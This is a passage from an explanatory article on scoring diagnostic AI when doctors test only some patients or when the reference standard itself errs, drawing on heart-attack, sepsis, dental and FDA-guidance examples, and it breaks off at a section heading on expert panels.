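| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Selective labels do not affect the two middle columns, since every tested patient has a result. These columns show that doctors ordered many tests that were predictably of little use. The researchers estimated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year.

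The last column is harder to interpret. Doctors did not test most of the patients with the highest predicted risk, which could mean that they missed heart attacks or that they had information that the model lacked. If the model's predictions were correct, testing its high-risk untested patients would have revealed 2,738 blockages, compared with the 266 that doctors found in the same held-out data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider the larger number implausible.

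They tested this suspicion with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors see these at the bedside, but the main model could not use them because many patients had none. When the researchers added the waveform to the model for the subset with an ECG, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors had been testing people with worrying ECGs and sending home people with similar records but reassuring ECGs. A model trained on the tested patients therefore overestimated the risk of the others. Anyone who had used its predictions to fill in the missing labels would have credited it with finding thousands of blockages that probably did not exist.

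### What happened to the untested patients

The researchers used an outcome that could occur whether or not a doctor had ordered a test, instead of filling in missing labels. They counted major adverse cardiac events in the 30 days after the visit: a late diagnosis of a blockage or of damaged heart muscle, a dangerous heart rhythm, or death. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the 30-day risk is above 2%.

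Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. It was 15.6% in the highest of ten risk groups, which contained 0.15% of the untested patients, and 6.8% in the next group, which contained 0.75%. These rates may be too low because, apart from deaths, the hospital's records included only patients who came back to the same health system.

A doctor might have recognised the danger but judged the patient too frail for surgery or a stent. The researchers had already excluded patients with recorded signs of such frailty, and they used the ECG again to look for unrecorded cases. Doctors give an ECG to anyone they suspect of a heart problem, even if they plan no invasive treatment. Yet 27% of the untested patients in the highest-risk quarter had no ECG, and 4.3% of those went on to an adverse event. That is lower than the 7.5% for the whole quarter, so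 doctors had information the model lacked. But 4.3% is still twice the threshold, and doctors apparently did not suspect a heart problem in these patients.

The conclusion assumes that the events came mostly from blockages a test would have found, and that treatment would have helped. It does not require the algorithm to be accurate, since the researchers used it only to choose which groups to examine. For the same reason, the study does not give the algorithm's sensitivity. A blockage that caused no event within 30 days does not appear in the data.

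### Shifts that test more and shifts that test less

For more direct evidence, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside anyone's control vary the treatment almost as a randomised trial would. Triage staff differ in what they notice and pass on to the doctor, so a patient's chance of a test depends partly on who is working when they arrive. The researchers studied 123,289 first visits and measured this chance by the testing rate among all the other patients on the same shift, allowing for the hour, day, week and year.

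On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better over the next year, but those with high predicted risk did. The researchers estimated that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the quarter of shifts that tested most would reduce one-year mortality by 2.5 percentage points from a base of 7.7%. This estimate is imprecise because the coefficient behind it, which measures how the effect of testing on deaths grows with risk, is about twice its standard error. The evidence for fewer diagnosed heart problems is weaker.

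The method assumes that patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts are alike in unrecorded ways, and that the shift affects later health only through testing. Both assumptions can be partly checked against the data. Age, sex, income and heart-disease risk factors barely differed between shifts, and tests on high-testing shifts were no more often positive than predicted risk would suggest. If busier or more careful triage teams had improved care in general, low-risk patients should have benefited too, but they did not. The result applies only to patients whom some shifts would test and others would not, which excludes people whom no shift would test.

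Differences between decision-makers can also help to score an AI. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with an evaluation method that uses these differences to avoid filling in every missing outcome. For diagnostic tests, this would mean evaluating the AI mainly on patients of the doctors who test most, because those patients have the fewest missing labels. But even these doctors may leave many patients untested. In the heart study, only 32% of the highest-risk patients were tested on the quarter of shifts with the most testing, compared with 6% on the shifts with the least.

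Doctors may differ in skill as well as in their willingness to test. A Stanford study of more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases, summarised by the university's economic policy institute, SIEPR, concluded that part of the variation in care reflects skill. If doctors who test more are also worse at choosing whom to test, a comparison between doctors mixes the effect of testing more with the effect of choosing patients less well.

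Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of their analysis on insurance claims from 4.4 million visits by patients with Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. They again found too much testing of low-risk patients and too little of high-risk patients. The claims contain no ECGs or arrival times, so the researchers could not repeat the check for unrecorded information or the natural experiment.

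### Counting the untested as negative

Many AI developers handle missing labels by recording every untested patient as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain that reviewing patients' charts one by one is too expensive, and that a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to untested ones. The official definition of some conditions, such as sepsis, can require a test that a doctor must first order.

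In the running example, this practice counts the 7,920 unverified patients as healthy. Sensitivity is 97%, the same as when researchers drop these patients, but specificity becomes 8,640/9,630, or 90%, which is almost exactly right. The 50% specificity that results from dropping them would at least make a reader suspicious, whereas 97% and 90% look like the results of an excellent test.

The damage is greater when doctors test some groups more than others. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a disease, and doctors test 80 of those people in group A but only 40 in group B. The records show 80 cases in A and 40 in B, so a model trained on them estimates the risk for people in B as half that of people in A.

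Scoring an AI against the same records hides the mistake. An AI that correctly flagged all 200 ill patients would appear to raise 20 false alarms in A and 60 in B. An AI that flagged only the 120 recorded cases would get a perfect score, despite missing the 80 ill patients the doctors had left out of the records.

### When unequal testing makes a model unequal

Chang and colleagues use *disparate censorship* for any difference in testing rates between groups, and *undertesting* for a difference in testing rates between patients at equal risk. Neither always makes a model work worse for one group. If two groups have the same characteristics and those characteristics carry the same risk, a model cannot tell the groups apart and performs equally well in both. Testing fewer people also does not make the labels less accurate if every untested patient is healthy.

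Problems arise when the groups differ. Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten characteristics that fully determined who was ill, and gave one group a higher risk than the other. They then raised doctors' risk threshold for testing the higher-risk group until the labels missed 68% of its cases. They trained models on these labels and scored the models against the patients' true status.

AUROC fell from 99.0% to 90.0% in the undertested group and from 98.3% to 85.0% in the fully tested group, so the gap between them grew from 0.7 to 5.0 percentage points. The fully tested group's AUROC probably fell further because its cases lay closer to the dividing line between ill and healthy. The disparity grew more in comparisons across groups. The researchers measured how often a model ranked an ill patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other. This rate differed depending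 on which group the ill patient came from, and the difference grew from 3.9 to 16.6 points.

Undertesting the lower-risk group, which had fewer cases to miss, did much less harm. With 26% of its cases missing from the labels, the AUROC gap was 1.0 point and the cross-group gap was 5.7 points.

In other simulations the groups had the same characteristics, but some of these characteristics were related to disease differently in each group. The AUROC gap reached 26.6 points with the heaviest undertesting, compared with 13.4 points when the labels missed no cases. In theory the gap can vanish if doctors' testing rule ranks the patients within each group in the same order as their true risk, but Chang and colleagues call this condition restrictive. They could measure these gaps only because they knew which simulated patients were ill.

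### How unequal testing is in practice

Many AI developers use MIMIC-IV, a public set of records from a Boston hospital. Chang and colleagues found that Black patients in these records were less likely than White patients to receive several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. The groups may have differed in need, so this does not show undertesting.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency patients of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score at the Boston hospital and one in Michigan. In Boston, matching reduced the racial difference in blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients remained slightly more likely to have blood cultures (10.3% against 9.5%), while Black patients were more likely to have troponin tests for heart damage (19.3%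 against 17.2%). The Michigan results were similar. These differences are much milder than the undertesting in the simulations, and neither group was consistently tested more. However, matching cannot rule out larger differences in true need, and the triage score may itself be biased.

A lower testing rate also does not prove that doctors missed more disease. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) examined 3.7 million emergency encounters that ended with a diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. Black patients had lower odds of related tests than White patients, and the researchers suggest that White patients may have received more unnecessary tests. If so, most of the extra tests would have been negative, and counting untested patients as negative would have caused few labelling errors.

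### Training around the missing labels

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) presents a training method for data in which doctors chose whom to test. The method first fits a model of disease to the tested patients and a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested. It then provisionally labels each untested patient with the predicted probability of disease, refits the disease model to all the patients, and repeats these two steps until the results settle. During refitting, it lowers the predicted risk of untested patients who resemble those whom doctors usually test. This offsets the tendency of ordinary training to underestimate risk in groups that doctors test less.

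In simulations where doctors tested a quarter of the patients, counting the untested as negative gave a median AUROC of 0.657. The new method reached 0.787, and training on the tested patients alone reached 0.815. But training on the tested patients alone was less reliable, with a lowest AUROC of 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. The researchers also tried the new method on hospital records of 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for sepsis. They treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them to imitate biased testing. The method's AUROC was 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on every diagnosis.

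The method assumes that recorded characteristics explain both disease and testing, apart from a group difference in testing. It also assumes that every type of patient has some chance of being tested, and it provides no information about types doctors never test. Chang and Wiens acknowledge that better training does not solve the evaluation problem. They could score their model only where they had simulated the disease or where nearly everyone was tested.

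### Scoring a model for a new hospital

A hospital that wants to buy an AI usually has no labels of its own, and its patients may differ from those in the developer's records. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate how a model would perform there using the developer's selectively labelled patients and unlabelled patients from the new hospital. With L for the model's error on a patient, the estimate is

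average error at the new hospital = average over the developer's patients of (relative frequency × tested / chance of a test × L).

Here "tested" is 1 for patients with a label and 0 for the rest. The relative frequency is how many times as common a type of patient is at the new hospital as at the old one. Suppose doctors at the old hospital tested one in five patients of some type, and this type is twice as common at the new hospital. Each labelled patient of this type then counts 2 × 5 = 10 times. Ulichney and Coston combine the weights with a second model that predicts the error from patients' characteristics. In experiments on eICU, a database of intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

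The estimate is valid under four assumptions:

- Labels at the old hospital are missing at random.
- Patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every type of patient at the old hospital had some chance of a test.
- The old hospital's records include enough of each type of patient found at the new one.

Researchers can partly test the third assumption against the data, but they cannot directly test the first two. The first is the one that failed in the heart-attack study, where the ECG influenced the doctors' decisions but was not available to the model. The method corrects for differences in the mix of patients and for the recorded part of doctors' judgement, but not for the unrecorded part.

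Experts can sometimes provide labels that are missing from patients' records. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* studies models that predict neurological recovery when earlier treatment decisions leave some patients without an observable outcome. It scores the model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, so that part of the score depends on how accurate the guesses are.

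### Symptoms that nobody recorded

Selective recording affects an AI's inputs as well as its labels. In *Observed, Curated, Reused*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) note that records contain only what clinicians noticed, tested and wrote down, so an unexamined symptom can become indistinguishable from one a doctor ruled out. They studied programs that suggest rare diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public database that lists each disease's symptoms and cites a source for each entry.

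The database's sources are often published reports on individual patients, and developers use the same reports to test the programs. Ahmed and colleagues tested the programs on 991 such patients, using versions of the database from before and after it first cited each patient's report. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct disease always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The main program's score rose from 0.26 to 0.84 once the database included the report. When they removed the entries citing the report from the later version, the score fell to 0.05. It fell below 0.26 partly because the removal also deleted symptoms that other papers supported. Adding unrelated papers from the same period changed the score by only 0.002.

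The researchers recommend that historical tests use only knowledge available when the doctor made the decision, and that tests of a program's ability to diagnose new patients exclude evidence from the patient's own report. Their attempts to compensate for unrecorded symptoms were less successful. One version of the program lowered a disease's score when the patient lacked an expected symptom. Tuning this penalty raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.074 to 0.229, but ignoring absent symptoms altogether gave 0.266. Adjusting for clinicians' testing patterns lowered the program's score on 230 cases from 0.066 to 0.050.

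## When the reference standard itself makes mistakes

Even when every patient receives the reference standard, some labels can be wrong. A laboratory culture may fail to grow the bacterium that is making a patient ill, and a radiologist may mistake a shadow for a fracture.

### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the target condition, an AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the reference standard has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose also that, among patients with the same true status, the AI's errors are unrelated to the reference standard's errors, which statisticians call **conditional independence**. The AI then flags 90% of the diseased patients whom the reference standard detected and 90% of those it missed.

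| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI positive** | 765 (720 diseased, 45 healthy) | 1,035 (180 diseased, 855 healthy) | 1,800 |
| **AI negative** | 485 (80 diseased, 405 healthy) | 7,715 (20 diseased, 7,695 healthy) | 8,200 |
| **Total** | 1,250 (800 diseased, 450 healthy) | 8,750 (200 diseased, 8,550 healthy) | 10,000 |

The researchers cannot see the numbers in brackets. They calculate a sensitivity of 765/1,250 = 61% and a specificity of 7,715/8,750 = 88%, so an AI that misses one in ten patients with the disease appears to miss about four in ten.

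Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the general formulas. Let p be the prevalence, Se and Sp the true sensitivity and specificity of the AI, and Seᵣ and Spᵣ those of the reference standard. Then

apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × Seᵣ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Spᵣ)] / [p × Seᵣ + (1 − p)(1 − Spᵣ)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × Sp × Spᵣ + p(1 − Se)(1 − Seᵣ)] / [(1 − p) × Spᵣ + p(1 − Seᵣ)].

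The first formula implies that apparent sensitivity is lower than true sensitivity by the share of reference-positive patients who are healthy, multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1). In the example, the difference is 450/1,250 × 0.8, or 29 percentage points. Apparent specificity is lower than true specificity by the share of reference-negative patients who are diseased, multiplied by the same factor. In the example, this is 200/8,750 × 0.8, or 2 points.

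If the AI's errors are unrelated to those of the reference standard, false alarms in the reference standard lower the AI's measured sensitivity, but missed cases do not. Suppose 1,000 patients have the disease, the AI detects 90% of them, and the reference standard misses a fifth but has no false alarms. The AI would then flag 720 of the 800 reference-positive patients, which is the correct 90%, because the 800 are a fair sample of the 1,000.

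The loss also depends on how common the disease is. With the same AI and reference standard, apparent sensitivity is 85% if half the patients are ill and 21% if one in a hundred is. In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients and randomly mislabelled 5% of them. The test's apparent sensitivity fell from 97.0% to 92.9%, and its apparent specificity fell from 85.0% to 79.4%. By the formula, the same 5% error rate would reduce apparent sensitivity from 97% to 28% in a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease.

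### When the AI and the reference standard share their mistakes

Conditional independence is a strong assumption, because some cases are harder than others for everyone and two methods that use the same image can miss the same lesion. If the AI's errors overlap with the reference standard's as much as possible, the AI flags all 800 diseased patients and all 450 healthy patients whom the reference standard flagged. Its apparent sensitivity is then 100%, although its true sensitivity and specificity are still 90%.

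Subtil and colleagues add a term for this to the formula. Let ξ be the extra probability, beyond what independence would produce, that both tests are positive in a diseased patient, and ε the same for a healthy patient. Apparent sensitivity rises by [pξ + (1 − p)ε] divided by the share of patients who are reference positive. Here ξ is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08 and ε is 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.045, so the rise is (0.008 + 0.0405)/0.125, or 39 points, which more than cancels the 29-point loss. At some smaller overlap the two effects would cancel exactly, and the reported sensitivity would be correct by luck.

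The table compares four AI systems scored against the same reference standard.

| AI | True sensitivity and specificity | Measured sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100%, 100% | 64%, 98% |
| Errors unrelated to the reference standard's | 90%, 90% | 61%, 88% |
| Errors overlap as much as possible | 90%, 90% | 100%, 94% |
| Copies the reference standard | 80%, 95% | 100%, 100% |

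The copy has the lowest true sensitivity of the four but the best measured results, so a buyer who relied on this study would choose it over the AI that never makes a mistake.

Training adjusts an AI model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible, so it can correct readers' occasional slips but tends to preserve the mistakes they make consistently. Suppose 100 X-rays show the same faint sign of disease. If dentists mark 80 as diseased and overlook 20 through inattention, the model learns the sign and flags all 100, which makes it more accurate than its labels. But if dentists don't recognise the sign and mark only 20, the model best matches the labels by calling all 100 clear. If dentists with the same habits also label the test images, most of the model's misses count as correct answers.

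McHugh and colleagues say that shared bias rarely inflates scores. That may be true when researchers compare a blood test with a doctor's diagnosis, but it is less plausible for an AI scored against the same kind of labels it learned from.

### AI for infection at the root of a tooth

Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, usually caused by infection. Dentists look for it on a periapical radiograph, a small X-ray of a few teeth and the bone around them. Cone-beam computed tomography (CBCT), a three-dimensional X-ray scan, shows the bone better but costs more and uses more radiation.

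Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, checked where the labels came from in 44 studies of AI for this disease. In 33, the label was a person's reading of the same image the AI received, and one study did not disclose its source. Only six used an independent test for disease present at the time, which was cone-beam CT (CBCT) in five and tissue in one. Two more used the outcome of treatment years later, and the last two combined a reading of the image with other information. Eleven studies tested an AI that reads CBCT scans, and none of these had a reference standard independent of the scan.

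The 44 studies are not a random sample of the field. The two researchers classified them with the help of an AI and checked each decision against the sentence in the study that supported it, but a second person did not repeat the classification.

A reading of the radiograph would be a good label if radiographs showed the disease reliably. Alkhattab and Bokhary collected the experiments that measured how reliably they do.

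| Jaws examined | Compared with | Detected by a single periapical radiograph | Detected by CBCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cadavers, digital X-ray | Tissue | 27% | 89% |
| The same cadavers, film X-ray | Tissue | 16% | |
| Dogs with induced disease | Tissue | 77% | 91% |
| Living patients, 1,508 teeth | CBCT | 55% | |

Radiographs missed disease in every comparison, but the share they missed ranged from about a quarter to five sixths. The size and position of the lesions may explain part of this range. In a computer simulation, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone were invisible below 1 mm near the front teeth and below 3 mm near the molars, so radiographs will look worse in a sample with many small lesions. The human tissue figures come from one series of 86 roots, and no one has measured the sensitivity of radiographs against tissue in living patients. *Endodontic disease detection*,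 a systematic review, rated the cadaver study's risk of bias from its reference standard as uncertain.

Alkhattab and Bokhary then asked what a reported sensitivity of 90% would mean if an AI simply reproduced the dentists' labels. They used

sensitivity for disease = reported sensitivity × label's sensitivity + (1 − reported specificity) × (1 − label's sensitivity).

If an AI has a reported sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98%, and the dentists' labels have a sensitivity of 27%, the AI's estimated sensitivity for actual lesions is 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or 26%. If the labels have a sensitivity of 55%, the estimate is 50%. The researchers call this a scenario rather than a correction, because an AI may also detect lesions that dentists overlook.

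One study, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions*, suggests that this can happen. It compared an AI's results in 177 cases with CBCT and with a reading of the ordinary radiograph. Against the reading, the AI had a sensitivity of 89% (58/65) and a specificity of 71% (80/112). Against CBCT, its sensitivity was 84% (85/101) and its specificity 93% (71/76). CBCT confirmed all 65 lesions found on the radiograph reading and showed 36 more. The AI flagged 27 of those 36, all of which counted as false alarms against the reading. If the AI had behaved as in the scenario, its sensitivity against CBCT would have been 68%.

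A second comparison suggests the opposite. *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs* (Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci, 2025) tested Diagnocat, a commercial platform, with CBCT as the reference standard. Alkhattab and Bokhary report that it detected 47.9% of the affected teeth, while clinicians detected 65.3%. In an earlier evaluation on 60 teeth, a product from the same family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference standard was two people's reading of the same radiographs. The patients and methods also differed, so the change in reference standard may not explain the whole gap.

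These results show why an AI's score against readers' labels from the same image cannot be converted into a sensitivity for disease. The score may be too high or too low, depending on how the AI performs on the lesions the readers missed, which are not identified in the study. Hiding the AI's output from the readers prevents it from influencing their labels, a problem covered in a later section, but the output and the labels would still be based on the same image.

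*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of AI systems that read CBCT, gives a pooled sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%. It rates the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because the studies described their reference standards incompletely. If their labels resemble those of the 11 CBCT studies above, the pooled figures mostly measure how well the AI agrees with people who read the same scans.

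A reading of the image is an adequate reference standard if the developer claims only that the AI finds dark areas at the root tip as a dentist would. But a dark area is not always an infection. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a series of 1,611 lesions in which 5.6% had another cause and a series of 236 surgical biopsies in which 42.4% had another cause. The second figure is higher partly because surgeons take biopsies from unusual cases.

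### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often the reference standard errs, they can work backwards. In the first table, 1,250 of 10,000 patients were reference positive. If D patients are truly diseased, the reference standard should flag 80% of them and 5% of the rest:

0.80 × D + 0.05 × (10,000 − D) = 1,250, so D = 1,000.

The same equation applies to the 1,800 patients whom the AI flagged, of whom 765 were reference positive:

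0.80 × x + 0.05 × (1,800 − x) = 765, so x = 900.

The AI therefore flagged 900 of the 1,000 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 90%. It cleared 8,200 patients, of whom 100 are diseased and 8,100 are healthy, so its specificity is 8,100/9,000 = 90%. *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance* (Umemneku Chikere, 2020) shows that the corrections published by Gart and Buck and by Staquet and colleagues both reduce to this arithmetic.

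When the disease is uncommon, small changes in the assumed accuracy of the reference standard greatly change the corrected result. If the researchers assume that its specificity is 96% instead of 95%, the corrected sensitivity becomes 82%. If they assume 94%, it becomes 101%, which is impossible. An error of one percentage point is hard to rule out, because measuring specificity requires a better reference standard, which the study lacked. In the dental example, the published sensitivities of a single radiograph range from 16% to 77%, so there is no obvious value to use.

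The correction also assumes conditional independence. Suppose the AI flags 90, rather than 45, of the 450 healthy patients whom the reference standard wrongly flagged, while its true sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The corrected sensitivity is then 96%, which is plausible but wrong.

A method by Emerson and colleagues does not need this assumption, but it gives a range instead of a single figure. In the example, 800 of the 1,250 reference-positive patients are diseased. The AI cleared 485 of the 1,250, so it must have flagged at least 315 of the 800. It could have flagged at most 765 of them, plus all 200 diseased patients the reference standard missed. Its sensitivity is therefore between 31.5% and 96.5%, and its specificity is between 83.5% and 90.7%. The range for sensitivity is wide even though the researchers know both of the reference standard's error rates exactly.

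In Umemneku Chikere's simulations, the Staquet correction performed better than one credited to Brenner. The formula she gives for Brenner's first method, which assumes independent errors, is the same as the formula for apparent sensitivity at the start of this section. Applying it to an already biased figure adds the bias a second time, which in the example turns the apparent 61% into 46%. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* suggests that Brenner meant the equations to predict apparent accuracy from true accuracy and that later users misread them as a correction.

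### Combining several imperfect tests

If no single test is good enough, researchers can combine several into a composite reference standard. Under its rule, a patient might count as diseased if either of two tests is positive, or only if both are.

Subtil and colleagues use an example in which prevalence is 10%, the index test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two reference tests each have 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The table gives the results if the errors of all three tests are unrelated.

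| Reference standard | Its sensitivity and specificity | Apparent sensitivity of the index test | Apparent specificity of the index test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 60%, 95% | 56% | 86% |
| Positive if either test is positive | 84%, 90% | 49% | 88% |
| Positive only if both are positive | 36%, 99.75% | 85% | 85% |

The "either" rule detects more disease than one test alone but gives a worse estimate of sensitivity, because it combines the false alarms of both tests. The "both" rule misses almost two thirds of the diseased patients but gives a much better estimate, because nearly everyone it labels as diseased is. Umemneku Chikere describes a proposal by Tang and colleagues to use both rules, calculating sensitivity from patients who are positive on every reference test and specificity from patients who are negative on every reference test. In this example, the estimates are 85%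 for sensitivity and 88% for specificity, when the true value of each is 90%.

This works less well if the tests all find advanced disease more easily than early disease. Patients positive on both reference tests then tend to be the obvious cases. If the AI detects 98% of these patients but only 90% of all patients with the disease, its apparent sensitivity under the "both" rule is 93%.

The rule must not include the index test, because the AI would then help set the label it is scored against. The FDA recommends that an expert panel create such a standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects specimens, and that the test's product labeling describe the standard clearly.

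### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

A **latent class model** allows for errors in every test. It assumes that each patient belongs to one of two unobserved groups, diseased or healthy, and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of results across several tests. Whether the data can determine these values depends first on how many quantities the data contain and how many the model has to estimate.

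Two tests in one population give four possible patterns of results. The four counts must add up to the number of patients, so only three of them are independent. The five unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence. Many combinations of values therefore fit the data perfectly. These three all reproduce the four counts in this section's first table.

| Prevalence | AI's sensitivity and specificity | Reference standard's sensitivity and specificity |
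|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90%, 90% | 80%, 95% |
| 12.5% | 61%, 88% | 100%, 100% |
| 18% | 100%, 100% | 42.5%, 94% |

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second population can solve the problem. Two tests in two populations give six independent pieces of information. If the tests are equally accurate in both places, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. Suppose a second hospital, where 30% of patients have the disease, uses the same tests. The AI there would flag 2,195 of 2,750 reference-positive patients, or 80%, compared with 61% at the first hospital. If the reference standard were perfect, these percentages would be the AI's sensitivity at each hospital, contradicting the assumption that its accuracy is the same at both. By the same reasoning, the AI can't be perfect either.

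The method fails if the two populations have the same prevalence, because the second population then adds no new information. It also gives wrong answers if accuracy differs between the populations. This is common, since patients in a specialist clinic often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

Three tests in one population are also enough. They give eight patterns, or seven independent pieces of information, and there are seven unknowns. If the tests' errors are unrelated, any agreement between two tests beyond chance must come from the disease. For tests 1 and 2, the covariance of their results, which measures this extra agreement, is

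a₁₂ = p(1 − p)(Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)(Se₂ + Sp₂ − 1).

Three tests form three such pairs. Multiplying a₁₂ by a₁₃ and dividing by a₂₃ cancels the terms for tests 2 and 3 and leaves p(1 − p)(Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)². The proportion of patients positive on all three tests then determines p. In the example by Subtil and colleagues, this recovers the index test's sensitivity and specificity of 90% without a reference standard.

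### When the tests in a latent class model are related

If two of the tests agree for a reason other than disease, the model still attributes their agreement to disease. Suppose the index test in the last example is an AI, another test is a radiologist who reads the same scans, and the third is a blood test whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Among 10,000 patients, 1,000 have the disease. The radiologist detects 600 of them and wrongly flags 450 healthy people. If the AI's errors were unrelated to the radiologist's, it would flag 540 of those 600 and 45 of those 450. Instead, it flags 590 and 315, because it and the radiologist respond to the same features of the scan.

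| | True value | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 14% |
| AI's sensitivity and specificity | 90%, 90% | 99%, 95% |
| Radiologist's sensitivity and specificity | 60%, 95% | 66%, 98% |
| Blood test's sensitivity and specificity | 60%, 95% | 41%, 94% |

The model's diseased group includes many healthy people whom both the AI and the radiologist flagged. The blood test was usually negative for these people, and those correct results now count as missed cases, so the test's estimated sensitivity falls by a third. Being in the diseased group now partly means having a scan that looks abnormal. Similarly, a model fitted to an AI's and two dentists' readings of the same radiographs would mostly estimate how well each detects lesions visible on a radiograph.

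Researchers cannot detect this from the data. The model has seven unknowns and seven pieces of information, so its estimates reproduce the counts exactly even when they are wrong. A fourth test gives 15 pieces of information for nine unknowns, which leaves six for checking the fit or modelling the dependence. But each related pair of tests adds up to two unknowns, one for diseased and one for healthy patients, and four tests form six pairs, so researchers still have to decide which pairs might be related. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy. It recommends that manufacturers report results for a range of models and assumptions.

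Bayesian versions add information from earlier studies or expert opinion, and Umemneku Chikere found that this information can strongly influence the estimates. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) evaluated models with a term for each possible relationship between tests. When they did not know which tests were related, they used prior assumptions that pull these terms towards zero. Such assumptions make the model workable, but if the data fit two explanations equally well, the one the model favours depends on the assumptions.

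*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, concludes that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. It also recommends allowing for dependence among diseased patients even if researchers are unsure it exists, because doing so loses little precision. The first conclusion does not hold in the example above. Scoring the AI against the radiologist alone would give a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 90%. These figures are closer to the truth than the latent class estimate because the shared errors happen to offset the radiologist's false alarms. Subtil and colleagues also found that the best method changed with the strength of the dependence, which researchers usually don't know.

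Latent class models can also estimate the accuracy of individual readers, which a later section covers.

### Why the FDA asks for percent agreement

The FDA's 2007 guidance, still listed as final in September 2026, is not binding on manufacturers. The FDA advises them to use a reference standard if one exists. If using it on every patient is impractical, they should use it on a subset and correct the estimates. If no reference standard exists, they should consider constructing one. They should report positive and negative percent agreement with another test only if constructing one is impossible.

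The agency's example shows why it wants a different name. A new test and an older one that is not a reference standard both examine 220 people. The new test is positive in 40 of the 44 people whom the older test flagged, a positive percent agreement of 90.9%. It is negative in 171 of the other 176, a negative percent agreement of 97.2%. According to a true reference standard, 51 people have the condition, and the new test has a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 99.4%. The two tests agree on 211 people, but both are wrong about seven of them, missing six cases and flagging one person without the condition.

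Percent agreement also changes with prevalence. If the study had included four times as many healthy people, positive percent agreement would have fallen from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test had changed. It also depends on which test is the comparator. If the new test is the comparator, positive percent agreement is 40 of 45, or 88.9%. For these reasons the FDA asks manufacturers to publish the full two-by-two table, describe the comparator and state how they calculated agreement. It also advises against reporting predictive values, because nobody knows which patients have the condition.

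Using the term "percent agreement" avoids a misleading claim, but doctors still can't learn from it how many sick patients an AI will miss. Reporting guidelines do not fully solve this either. Alkhattab and Bokhary note that CLAIM and STARD-AI call for a description of the reference standard, but not for a statement of whether it was independent of the index test. They propose adding this to an existing CLAIM item, which would require one more sentence from authors.

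Measuring the shared errors requires an independent reference standard for at least some patients, including some on whom the two tests agree. Some researchers recheck only the disagreements and change the labels accordingly, which the FDA rejects. In the FDA's example, this would raise overall agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% and give the new test an apparent sensitivity of 98% (45/46), while the six cases that both tests missed would still count as correct negatives. The FDA's alternative is to verify all nine disagreements and a random sample of the 211 agreements. A random third of the 171 people who were negative on both tests would include, on average, two of the six missed cases.

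## Turning several doctors' opinions into one label

When no available test is good enough to check an AI against, researchers often have several clinicians judge each case, then combine their opinions into one label. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues) reviewed 318 studies from 2012 to 2022 that used such a panel. In 31% of them, the test being evaluated was an AI or other software.

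### Building a panel

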